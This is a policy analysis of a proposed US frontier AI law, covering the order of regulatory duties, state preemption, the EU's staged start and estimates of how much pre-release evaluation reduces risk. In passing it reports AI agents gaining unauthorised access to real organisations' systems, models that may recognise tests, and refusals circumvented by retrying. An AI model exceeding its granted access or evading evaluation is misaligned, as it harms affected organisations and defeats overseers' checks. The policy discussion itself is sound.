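Regulators need a way to measure a capability before they can set a limit on it, and they have to set that limit before evaluators can check whether a model exceeds it. Before a frontier developer can hire an auditor, someone has to decide who is qualified to do the audit and what standard to use. Penalties for poor safeguards come last, because a court needs the findings of an evaluation or audit as evidence.

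Suppose researchers need 24 months to develop an accepted test for loss of control, the agency needs 8 months to set a limit by rule, and the first evaluation takes a month. The earliest enforceable result comes after

24 + 8 + 1 = 33 months

Hiring the evaluators might take 12 months, but this adds no time to the total if the agency does it during the research. If the agency waits until it has set the limit, the total rises to 45 months. Even on the faster schedule, a statute that made the limit binding after one year would do so 21 months before the agency was ready.

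Khan makes a similar point about grants to new assessment organisations. They belong near the start of any realistic timetable, although OpenAI presents them as a supporting detail. Khan also warns against building several new functions at once, since they would all need the same few experts.

A rushed sequence can also give developers too much influence. An agency with six months to produce a test would be tempted to adopt one that a developer had already written. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the measure of self-improving AI with developers, using data they supply, and whoever defines that measure largely decides what counts as dangerous. Khan accepts that CAISI needs developers' expertise, but wants published methods, independent validation and a public body with the final say.

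| Duty | What it needs first | Can it start at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | A list of contents, which SB 53 and the EU Code already provide | Yes |
| Don't retaliate against whistleblowers | A definition of protected reports and a place to complain | Yes |
| Report incidents | A definition and an office to receive reports | Yes, if the statute provides both |
| Keep unevaluated models off government systems | A recognised evaluation | No |
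| Undergo a compliance audit | A framework with a record to check, audit standards and auditors | No |
| Pass a test for loss of control | An accepted measure, a limit and evaluators | No |

Khan considers published frameworks and transparency reports the part of the blueprint closest to ready. Whistleblower protection is also easy to legislate because Congress can copy existing statutes. The June discussion draft did so without requiring a new agency or test. An employee who faced retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. The remedies included reinstatement and double back pay. The draft also borrowed from the law that protects federal employees, which covers reports of a specific danger to public safety, so an employee could have been protected before the developer's other duties began.

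The government needs no new power to impose the ban on government use, because it controls its own purchases. But until a recognised evaluation exists, the ban would cover either every frontier model or none.

### Requiring technology that does not exist yet

Mechanisms built into AI chips would take the longest to arrive. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms that could help governments monitor developers or enforce limits on them. Some are usable now. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. When customers cooperate, software can identify AI training from power and network use with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

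The mechanisms that international treaties would need most are the least mature. They include tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari writes that these "do not yet exist at governance grade", and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. On that estimate, if work began in March 2027, the meters would come into wide use sometime between September 2032 and March 2035.

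A law that required such meters within a year would therefore impose a duty nobody could meet, and regulators would have to ignore the breach or punish every developer for it. A mandate can sometimes push companies to develop the technology it requires. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut their main pollutants by about 90 percent before they knew how, and catalytic converters reached most new American cars in 1975, although the government postponed the full standards several times. But regulators could already measure exhaust, whereas the missing technology for AI chips is the measuring device itself.

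A drafter could require cloud records now, fund research on meters, and require their use a fixed time after independent tests show that they work. The research should start now too, because Ansari expects chip production to become less concentrated, which would make hardware rules harder to apply.

### A timetable for the FRONTIER Act

Some duties in the FRONTIER Act begin at enactment and others after a fixed period. The duty to retain a verifier begins only after the government has licensed one. The table uses an assumed enactment date of 1 March 2027 and compares a regulator that meets every deadline with one that issues its rules and opens its reporting channels a year late.

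| Date | Regulator on time | Regulator a year late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Transparency reports and preemption begin | Same |
| 28 August 2027 | Three sets of rules and two reporting channels are ready; first verifier gets a licence | Nothing is ready |
| 1 March 2028 | Large developers must have frameworks, auditors and registrations | Same duties, but no rules on what a framework must contain |
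| 28 August 2028 | Very large developers must have a verifier | Rules and channels are ready; first verifier gets a licence |
| 1 March 2029 | First review of the coverage thresholds is due | Same |
| 28 August 2029 | No new duty | Very large developers must have a verifier |

A year's delay is realistic, since CISA's incident-reporting rule was already that late in October 2026.

In the late scenario, large developers must publish frameworks on 1 March 2028 that cover the topics listed in the Act, but no rule yet sets a minimum for any topic, so a paragraph on each might be enough to comply. The developers would then have to rewrite their frameworks when the rules arrived six months later.

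Transparency reports have a similar problem even if the regulator is on time. From the first day, a developer must describe in its reports the risk assessments it has carried out under its framework. But the Act doesn't require developers to have a framework until a year later, so a developer without one could truthfully report that it had carried out no such assessments.

The simplest remedy is to put temporary content in the statute:

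"If the Under Secretary has not issued rules by the deadline, the minimum requirements in the Schedule apply until the rules take effect."

Congress could base the schedule on SB 53 and the EU Code, which the leading developers already know.

The verifier duty has a better starting date, because no developer has to hire a verifier before any are available. Audits could start the same way, a year after the government recognises the first qualified auditor. A drafter should also set a date after which government staff do the audits if nobody has qualified.

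### How preemption could leave a gap

The FRONTIER Act bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The Act sets no start date for the ban, so it would normally apply from enactment.

The word "new" could mean obligations that a state creates after the Act passes, in which case SB 53 would survive, or it could mean any obligation beyond those in federal law. The summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office supports the broader reading, because it says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. But courts start with a statute's text, and a developer and a state could each make a reasonable case from it.

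Under the broader reading, California would lose its power to require incident reports on 1 March 2027, and the federal channel would open 180 days later. If the channel opened a year late, the gap would last about 18 months. For a year, developers would have no enforceable duty to maintain a safety framework. Illinois's audits, due to begin in January 2028, would never start.

Some protections would remain during the gap. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders from the first day, and people harmed by a model could still sue under ordinary state law. Most developers would probably leave their frameworks online, but no state could fine a developer for ignoring its framework.

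Some of the gap would be permanent, because the ban protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to developers that cross the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. If a company trained a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a state could not require it to report an incident, and the federal government would not.

### Three versions of preemption

For three years, the June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, these included California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data and part of its law on watermarking AI-generated content. The document says the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws, but Roll Call found that the draft treated them like any others it preempted. The Washington Examiner's *The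 pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the frontier laws, while DLA Piper concluded that it could preempt all three.

Federal frameworks would have been due a year after enactment. If preemption had begun at enactment, large developers would have had no enforceable framework duty for the first of the three years.

The July bill is narrower, but its ban on state duties has no end date. States could probably still require training data summaries unrelated to catastrophic risk. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because protecting an employee from dismissal isn't disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. Capitol Releases reported that Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed its preemption over seven weeks. ARI still objected to the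 preemption of state safeguards.

Trahan's proposals of 19 November would let states keep laws that are stronger than the federal rules, so the legal text would have to define "stronger". If it compared only the written deadlines, California's 15 days for incident reports would count as weaker than the July bill's 72 hours. The federal rule would then displace California's even if the federal reporting channel hadn't opened and California's was the only one developers could comply with. The federal minimum should therefore displace a state duty only once developers can comply with its federal equivalent.

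One clause could do this for each duty separately:

"A state requirement on incident reporting, safety frameworks or audits remains enforceable until the corresponding federal requirement is in force, the Under Secretary has issued the rules it depends on, and any necessary reporting channel is open. If the federal requirement lapses, the state requirement applies again."

A court can check whether the conditions are met, so an official could not end state enforcement early by declaring the federal system ready. Some developers would face both state and federal duties for a while, but states can reduce the duplication. SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services recognise a federal incident-reporting system that is at least substantially equivalent. Developers can then meet the state duty by using that system.

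### One national rule or several

The sponsors argue that the most advanced models are built in one state and used in all fifty. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they wrote in an article that DLA Piper quotes. A single rule would also protect people in the 47 states that have no frontier law and spare developers from checking each incident against several definitions. The White House made a related argument in March 2026 when it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

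State attorneys general could also sue to enforce a national rule, so it need not depend on one enforcer. Trahan's office compares this to the Clean Air Act, under which states help enforce federal standards.

Critics answer that states act when Congress doesn't. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a minimum standard into a "federal ceiling" and called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". States can also try different approaches. Illinois added audits to California's model within a year, and the FRONTIER Act then included audits too.

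The burden of different state laws depends on whether they conflict. A developer that files every report within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, so this difference adds little work. Different definitions of an incident add more, and if one state required publication of details that another kept secret, the laws would conflict. The three current laws are similar enough that Congress doesn't need to displace them quickly. The case for a national rule would be much stronger if many more states passed frontier AI laws with different definitions.

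### The EU's staged start

The EU applied providers' duties from 2 August 2025 but delayed the Commission's power to fine them by a year. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. No member state had a comparable frontier law to displace, so the EU avoided the gap that Khan describes.

The AI Act also allowed the Commission to issue common rules if the Code of Practice was late or inadequate, but the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent provision.

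The EU mostly kept to this schedule. The Code was due on 2 May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, which left providers 23 days before their duties began. Dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause that month, but the Commission refused. Its fining powers also began on time, though the regulation on how to use them took effect eight days later.

Other parts of the Act fell further behind schedule. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026 but relied on technical standards that were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. The frontier duties stayed closer to schedule because they could begin with a voluntary code that took less than a year to write.

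A drawback of staging is that incidents can happen before fines apply. The breach that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, for example, fell in the year without fines. The extra time for older models matters little for safety if providers retire them before 2027, but a model that stays popular gets two years without a binding duty. A drafter could shorten both periods for simple duties such as incident reporting, and keep them for duties that require new tests.

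### Revising the rules or letting them expire

The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review the rules on frameworks every year and the coverage thresholds at least every two years. Changes must go through the usual notice and public comment. A new threshold can't take effect until 180 days after the final rule.

In the example timetable, the first threshold review is due on 1 March 2029. If the rulemaking takes 240 days, the new threshold takes effect after

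240 + 180 = 420 days

or in late April 2030, more than three years after enactment. That is reasonable for a rule that decides which companies the law covers, since they need time to prepare. It is too slow for a list of tests that may need changing every quarter.

American agencies can skip advance comment for "good cause", but courts interpret this exception narrowly. Congress could instead authorise temporary updates to the technical lists:

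"The Under Secretary may add or replace a test by giving 30 days' notice. The change expires after 12 months unless the Under Secretary confirms it after public comment."

This keeps public comment without delaying urgent updates. The expiry date also prevents a hasty choice from becoming permanent by default.

A *sunset clause* ends all or part of a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The June draft would have ended its transparency and verification duties, its new centre and its preemption after three years. Trahan's office said the end of preemption would force Congress to stay involved. The July bill dropped all these end dates.

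A sunset gives Congress a reason to correct early mistakes, but it can also end a useful law because of an unrelated dispute. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about threats, lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 when Congress failed to renew it. Roll Call reported that political objections to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, helped delay a long-term renewal. A three-year limit would also make it harder to recruit experts, and a private firm might not invest in becoming a licensed verifier if its market could disappear so soon.

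It would be better to put a sunset on preemption than on the safety duties. If Congress didn't renew preemption, developers would keep their federal duties and states would regain their power to add to them. Companies that wanted a single national rule would have to persuade Congress that the federal system deserved renewal.

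## Judging whether the measures would reduce the risk

A law can have clear definitions, a working regulator and large fines, and still prevent few disasters. To judge a measure, an analyst can list the steps by which it would prevent harm, estimate how often each would succeed, and ask what evidence supports each estimate.

### The causal chain

A mandatory evaluation prevents harm only if four things happen:

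1. The law covers the dangerous model.
2. The evaluator finds the danger.
3. The finding changes the developer's decision.
4. The change prevents harm that would otherwise have occurred.

Suppose the law covers 80 percent of dangerous models, evaluators find 60 percent of the dangers in them, half of the findings change a decision, and half of those changes prevent harm that would not have been avoided anyway. The share of the total risk that the evaluation removes is

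0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12

or 12 percent. If the evaluator can block a release, the third figure might rise to 90 percent, and the evaluation removes

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.216

or about 22 percent. The inputs are invented. With pessimistic guesses of 60, 30, 20 and 20 percent the result is under 1 percent, and with optimistic ones of 90, 80, 90 and 70 percent it is 45 percent. The exercise is more useful for finding the weak link than for producing a headline number.

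The calculation also assumes that every dangerous model carries the same risk, that the evaluation creates no new risk, and, least realistically, that the links are independent. In the table, half of the risk comes from careful developers and half from careless ones, with the same averages as before.

| | Careful developers | Careless developers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds the danger | 90% | 30% | 60% |
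| Finding changes the decision | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Change prevents harm that would otherwise occur | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Risk removed, at 80% coverage | 13% | 2% | 7% |

The true reduction is 7 percent, because the evaluation works best on developers who would probably have fixed the problem themselves. Suppose the power to block raises the chance of a changed decision to 90 percent for careless developers too. The evaluation then removes 17 percent of their risk and 15 percent of the total risk. The power to block roughly doubles the benefit, and all of the gain comes from the careless developers.

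An analyst should also compare the benefit with the cost of delay. In the earlier example, a model had an expected loss of $2 billion, and a 28-day delay cost the public $770 million in benefits. Once a model is covered, an evaluation with blocking power removes 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 27 percent of its risk, worth $540 million. On these figures, holding back every model for 28 days would cost more than it saves. Testing models while developers prepare to release them would be worthwhile, as would a longer wait for models that show a worrying capability early on.

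### Where the numbers could come from

Coverage is the easiest link to estimate: list the models that evaluators consider dangerous and check each against the law's definitions. Detection is harder, because nobody knows how many dangers the evaluators missed. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count fish in a lake, and their method works here if two teams test the same models separately. Suppose one team finds 12 dangers, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, so its detection rate is about 60 percent, and the models contain about

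12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 dangers

The estimate is too optimistic if both teams tend to miss the same things, as they might when a model recognises a test.

For the third link, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose in *Who Can Say No?* that companies publish how many decisions were challenged, how many changed after a challenge, and how many were stopped. They consider the second number the most informative. A company could inflate it with trivial challenges, so an outsider would need to check a sample. *Who Can Say No?* adds that outsiders at most laboratories can currently ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Karpf (2026) makes the same point in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* about Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank supervisors. He argues that banks listen to their supervisors because serious government penalties back up what the supervisors say.

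The fourth link depends on what would have happened otherwise, which no record can show directly. A regulator could get closer by making the developer file its release plan and intended safeguards before it sees the findings. A drafter could collect most of the other data with one clause:

"Each year the Office shall publish the number of models evaluated, the dangers found, the decisions changed because of a finding, and the dangers discovered later in models that an evaluation had cleared."

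Incident reporting works through a different causal chain, and the agent incidents of summer 2026 give some evidence about it. OpenAI's disclosure of its breach led Anthropic to scan about 141,000 of its own test transcripts. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic found three previously missed incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. At OpenAI, however, engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July, and a reporting duty can't help until someone at the company recognises the incident.

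### What compliance studies have found

These sums assume that developers obey the law. If only half of them do, 12 percent becomes 6 percent. The frontier laws are new, so much of the evidence on compliance comes from voluntary commitments and older AI rules.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well they kept their promises to the Biden administration. The average score was 52 percent overall and 17 percent for protecting model weights. The study relied on public information, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it got no credit. That is a reason to distrust the 17 percent in particular, since companies rarely describe their security in detail.

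Binding rules can be less effective when companies decide for themselves whether the rules apply. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Many of the other employers may not have been covered by the law, but outsiders can't tell which, because the law gives employers much discretion over whether their software counts. Governments are not reliably better at following their own rules. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of public records that could verify that fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements had been implemented.

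In February 2026, Fortune reported an early dispute over SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. If a state can't tell whether a developer has kept its promise, the law's $1 million penalty gives neither of them much guidance.

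The clearest evidence for the EU Code comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after providers' duties had begun. Outside evaluators had the model for one week, rather than the Code's 20 business days. This doesn't prove a breach, because Anthropic's own tests may have lasted longer.

### Too weak for loss of control

ARI wants substantial changes to the FRONTIER Act but broadly accepts its approach. The AI Futures Project doubts that such domestic measures can be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that developers would need many years of slower progress before anyone could align superintelligent AI with high confidence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that reducing the risk to a very low level probably requires an international agreement.

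Lifland was responding to a post of 30 November 2026 in which Amodei set out principles for legislation and announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by six weeks. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning.) Under the AI Futures Project's model, this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the six weeks.

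A waiting period before a developer can use each new model for its own AI research does better, because it applies to every generation of models. In the median estimates, a 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The ranges around these medians are very wide, and the figures for the longer wait depend on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

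A test before public release does even less about a model that escapes during development. Suppose 70 percent of the risk of losing control arises before release. The test then covers only 30 percent of the 80 percent, or 24 percent, and the risk it removes falls from 12 percent to

0.24 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.036

or less than 4 percent. A law that requires evaluation before the first internal use would recover most of the difference, although the third link remains weak unless someone can halt the work.

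Lifland supports weak measures but objects to relying on them alone. He favors mandatory risk assessments, government or licensed testing, and evaluators with roughly the access of employees, and he would give the government power to block both releases and internal training. A more optimistic reply is that strong systems often start small. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older control mechanisms, from football referees to missile inspections, and found that almost every one began as a single rule adopted by one party. But their list includes only mechanisms that survived, so we can't tell from it how many small beginnings failed, and Lifland argues that there may not be time for small measures to grow.

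### Whether the model is the right target

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make nearly the opposite criticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that superintelligence is a useful basis for policy. They argue that harm depends on how people use a model and what defences they face. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Spam filters and banks' fraud checks are better placed to stop the fraud, and they work whichever model wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most effort into *resilience*, society's ability to resist and recover from attacks, instead of trying to keep capabilities from people who would misuse them.

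*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), a cybersecurity paper, supports part of this. It examines the delay between the publication of a security fix and its delivery to users. GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Regulators cannot recall that model, but if a browser maker cut the delay from ten days to two, attackers would have a fifth of the time, whatever model they used.

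Defences also have limits. In October 2026, researchers disclosed so many critical software vulnerabilities that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, takes the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working, since people and money are going into repairs. He also expects the number of vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time before it levels off. Defences against biological weapons are more limited, because a vaccine takes months to develop, make and deliver, while a software company can send out a fix overnight.

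The two approaches are more compatible than the argument suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, funding for research on AI risks, and more technical expertise in government. Defenders can also use evaluations to learn which threats to expect. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies to the fourth link in the causal chain. Blocking a model prevents little harm where society's defences are good, so a regulator should concentrate on dangers for which they are poor.

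### Foreign and open-weight developers

Blocking the release of a closed model prevents little misuse if people can already download a rival's model with the same abilities for free. A release gate therefore reduces misuse mainly in the period before open-weight models catch up.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long ago a public closed model first reached the leading open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI compares models on its own capability index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight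 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) cover only hacking ability.

| What the comparison measures | Source | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Raschka | About 3 months |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed | Mozilla | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
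| Hacking, October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may, deliberately or not, train their models on public questions, so the lag on private tests is probably the better guide to a new danger.

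If a gate holds back a closed model for *D* months and open-weight models lag by *L* months, the gate keeps the capability from the public for at most

min(*D*, *L*)

A 28-day test therefore delays access to a new capability by up to 28 days. A permanent ban delays access by about three months for general ability, or six to seven months for hacking, unless the gate also applies to open-weight developers. Suppose defenders would need 24 months to protect themselves against a new form of attack, and harm would otherwise occur at a steady rate over that time. A six-month delay would then prevent 25 percent of the harm. Using that figure instead of 50 percent for the fourth link halves the evaluation's benefit, from 12 percent to 6 percent.

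The limit is approximate. Raschka counts from public releases, and laboratories may have reached the same scores privately earlier. Some open-weight developers also train on the outputs of closed models, so withholding a closed model could slow them down. The limit applies only to misuse by the public, so blocking an unsafe model can still stop that model from escaping.

Later copies have weaker safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it was set. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few more attempts got around the refusal. Price is no obstacle either, since a long simulated attack with DeepSeek's model cost about $1.19. The attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus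 4.6, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Regulators have some power over foreign developers. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and models with systemic risk get no exemption for being open. Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets is harder. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, though well behind the strongest closed American models. Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but the results only inform defenders. According to Mozilla, US policymakers debated a ban on open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it.

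AISI describes the lag as time to prepare for defenders who can already use the best closed models. By that reasoning, a law that holds back a model with strong hacking skills should let vetted defenders use it in the meantime, because otherwise they would start preparing no earlier than attackers.

### False assurance

Evaluations can also increase risk if people trust a clean result too much. In the first example, evaluators miss 40 percent of the dangers in covered models, and these missed dangers account for 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 percent of the total risk. If a clean result makes developers and customers careless enough to raise the risk from missed dangers by a quarter, the evaluation adds 8 percentage points of risk and removes 12, for a net reduction of 4 points. If carelessness raises the risk from missed dangers by 37.5 percent, the evaluation has no net benefit.

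Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how a statement can reassure more than its evidence allows. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as the point at which AI has dramatically accelerated progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Working from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

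METR published two documents on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Other reasonable assumptions about the benchmark data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, a range too wide for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in practice.

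Outside checking succeeded here, because an evaluator with unusual access found an understatement that the public could not have found. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already concluded that the report's February 2026 edition did not adequately support its finding of very low risk, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

But the correction came almost three months after the August report, and readers can't check most of it. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. Another METR review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions to that review, but it could have vetoed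 publication. A law could have an official, rather than the developer, decide what to redact, and let the evaluator describe what is missing.

It is less clear whether METR's finding changed anything. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that in its risk report Anthropic several times conceded the substance of an objection but left its conclusions unchanged. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the November assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had already passed its acceleration threshold. Cotra quotes a securities filing from the same week, in which Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. It announced the six-week training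 delay later that month. Outsiders can't tell whether METR's work influenced the new wording or the delay, so even this well-documented case provides little evidence on the third link.

Outside review can also miss problems the developer hasn't noticed. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its automated safety filters that it had not noticed earlier. An evaluator who read only the developer's documents would have had no reason to look for the gap, but randomly timed attacks on the live product might have found it within weeks.

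### The burden on smaller companies

Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more revenue. The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, offers some evidence of the effect. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors in the week after enforcement began. The websites dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, and concentration in that market rose by 17 percent.

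The frontier laws have a much narrower scope. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company at the threshold for mandatory audits has spent $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year. A $3 million audit would equal 0.9 percent of its annual AI spending. For a developer just inside the top tier, the audit and a $9 million verification team would together equal a little under 0.4 percent. The smaller company would spend more than twice as large a share, but neither share is large enough to determine who can compete at the frontier.

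Regulators' discretion threatens competition more than fees do. If officials decide case by case which models may be released, a company with a large Washington office has an advantage over a start-up with better safeguards. Established developers also gain if the regulator adopts tests that they designed around their own models. Published limits, fixed testing periods and government control of the tests reduce both advantages. These measures would be worth having even if no company had tried to use regulation against its rivals.

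### What scoring schemes measure

Several research groups score AI regulation, but a high score does not necessarily mean that the rules reduce risk. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares seven countries and the EU. It assesses each government's whole set of laws, strategies and guidance, because a single prominent law can hide gaps elsewhere. Each score corresponds to a described level of performance and cites the provision behind it, so other researchers can check the judgement. The criteria include coverage of serious risks, protection for affected people, and whether institutions have the means to carry out their commitments. The paper states that its scores rate what governments have put in writing and do not estimate enforcement success or outcomes.

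Gaikwad and colleagues designed their scheme for governments' own use of AI, but its four questions apply more widely: who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the problem. They tested it on North Carolina by interviewing nine members of the state's AI council and analysing 49 documents from 19 states. The state was legally required to track its own AI systems, but AI-specific ways to challenge or correct a decision were still advisory. Gaikwad and colleagues warn that a government may earn public trust through such visible steps before it gives anyone real protection.

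The same questions reveal a gap in the FRONTIER Act. A company that a model has attacked can complain, but the bill gives it no right to have the complaint reviewed or the problem corrected.

Both schemes can help a drafter find missing powers before anyone has outcome data, but laws with the same good score can have very different results. Suppose two countries pass the same text, and evaluators in one find 60 percent of dangers, while those in the other find only 15 percent because they are short of staff. If the other links are the same, the first law removes 12 percent of the risk and the second 3 percent. A scheme that counts budgets might reflect some of the difference, but only test results and later incidents would show how large it was.
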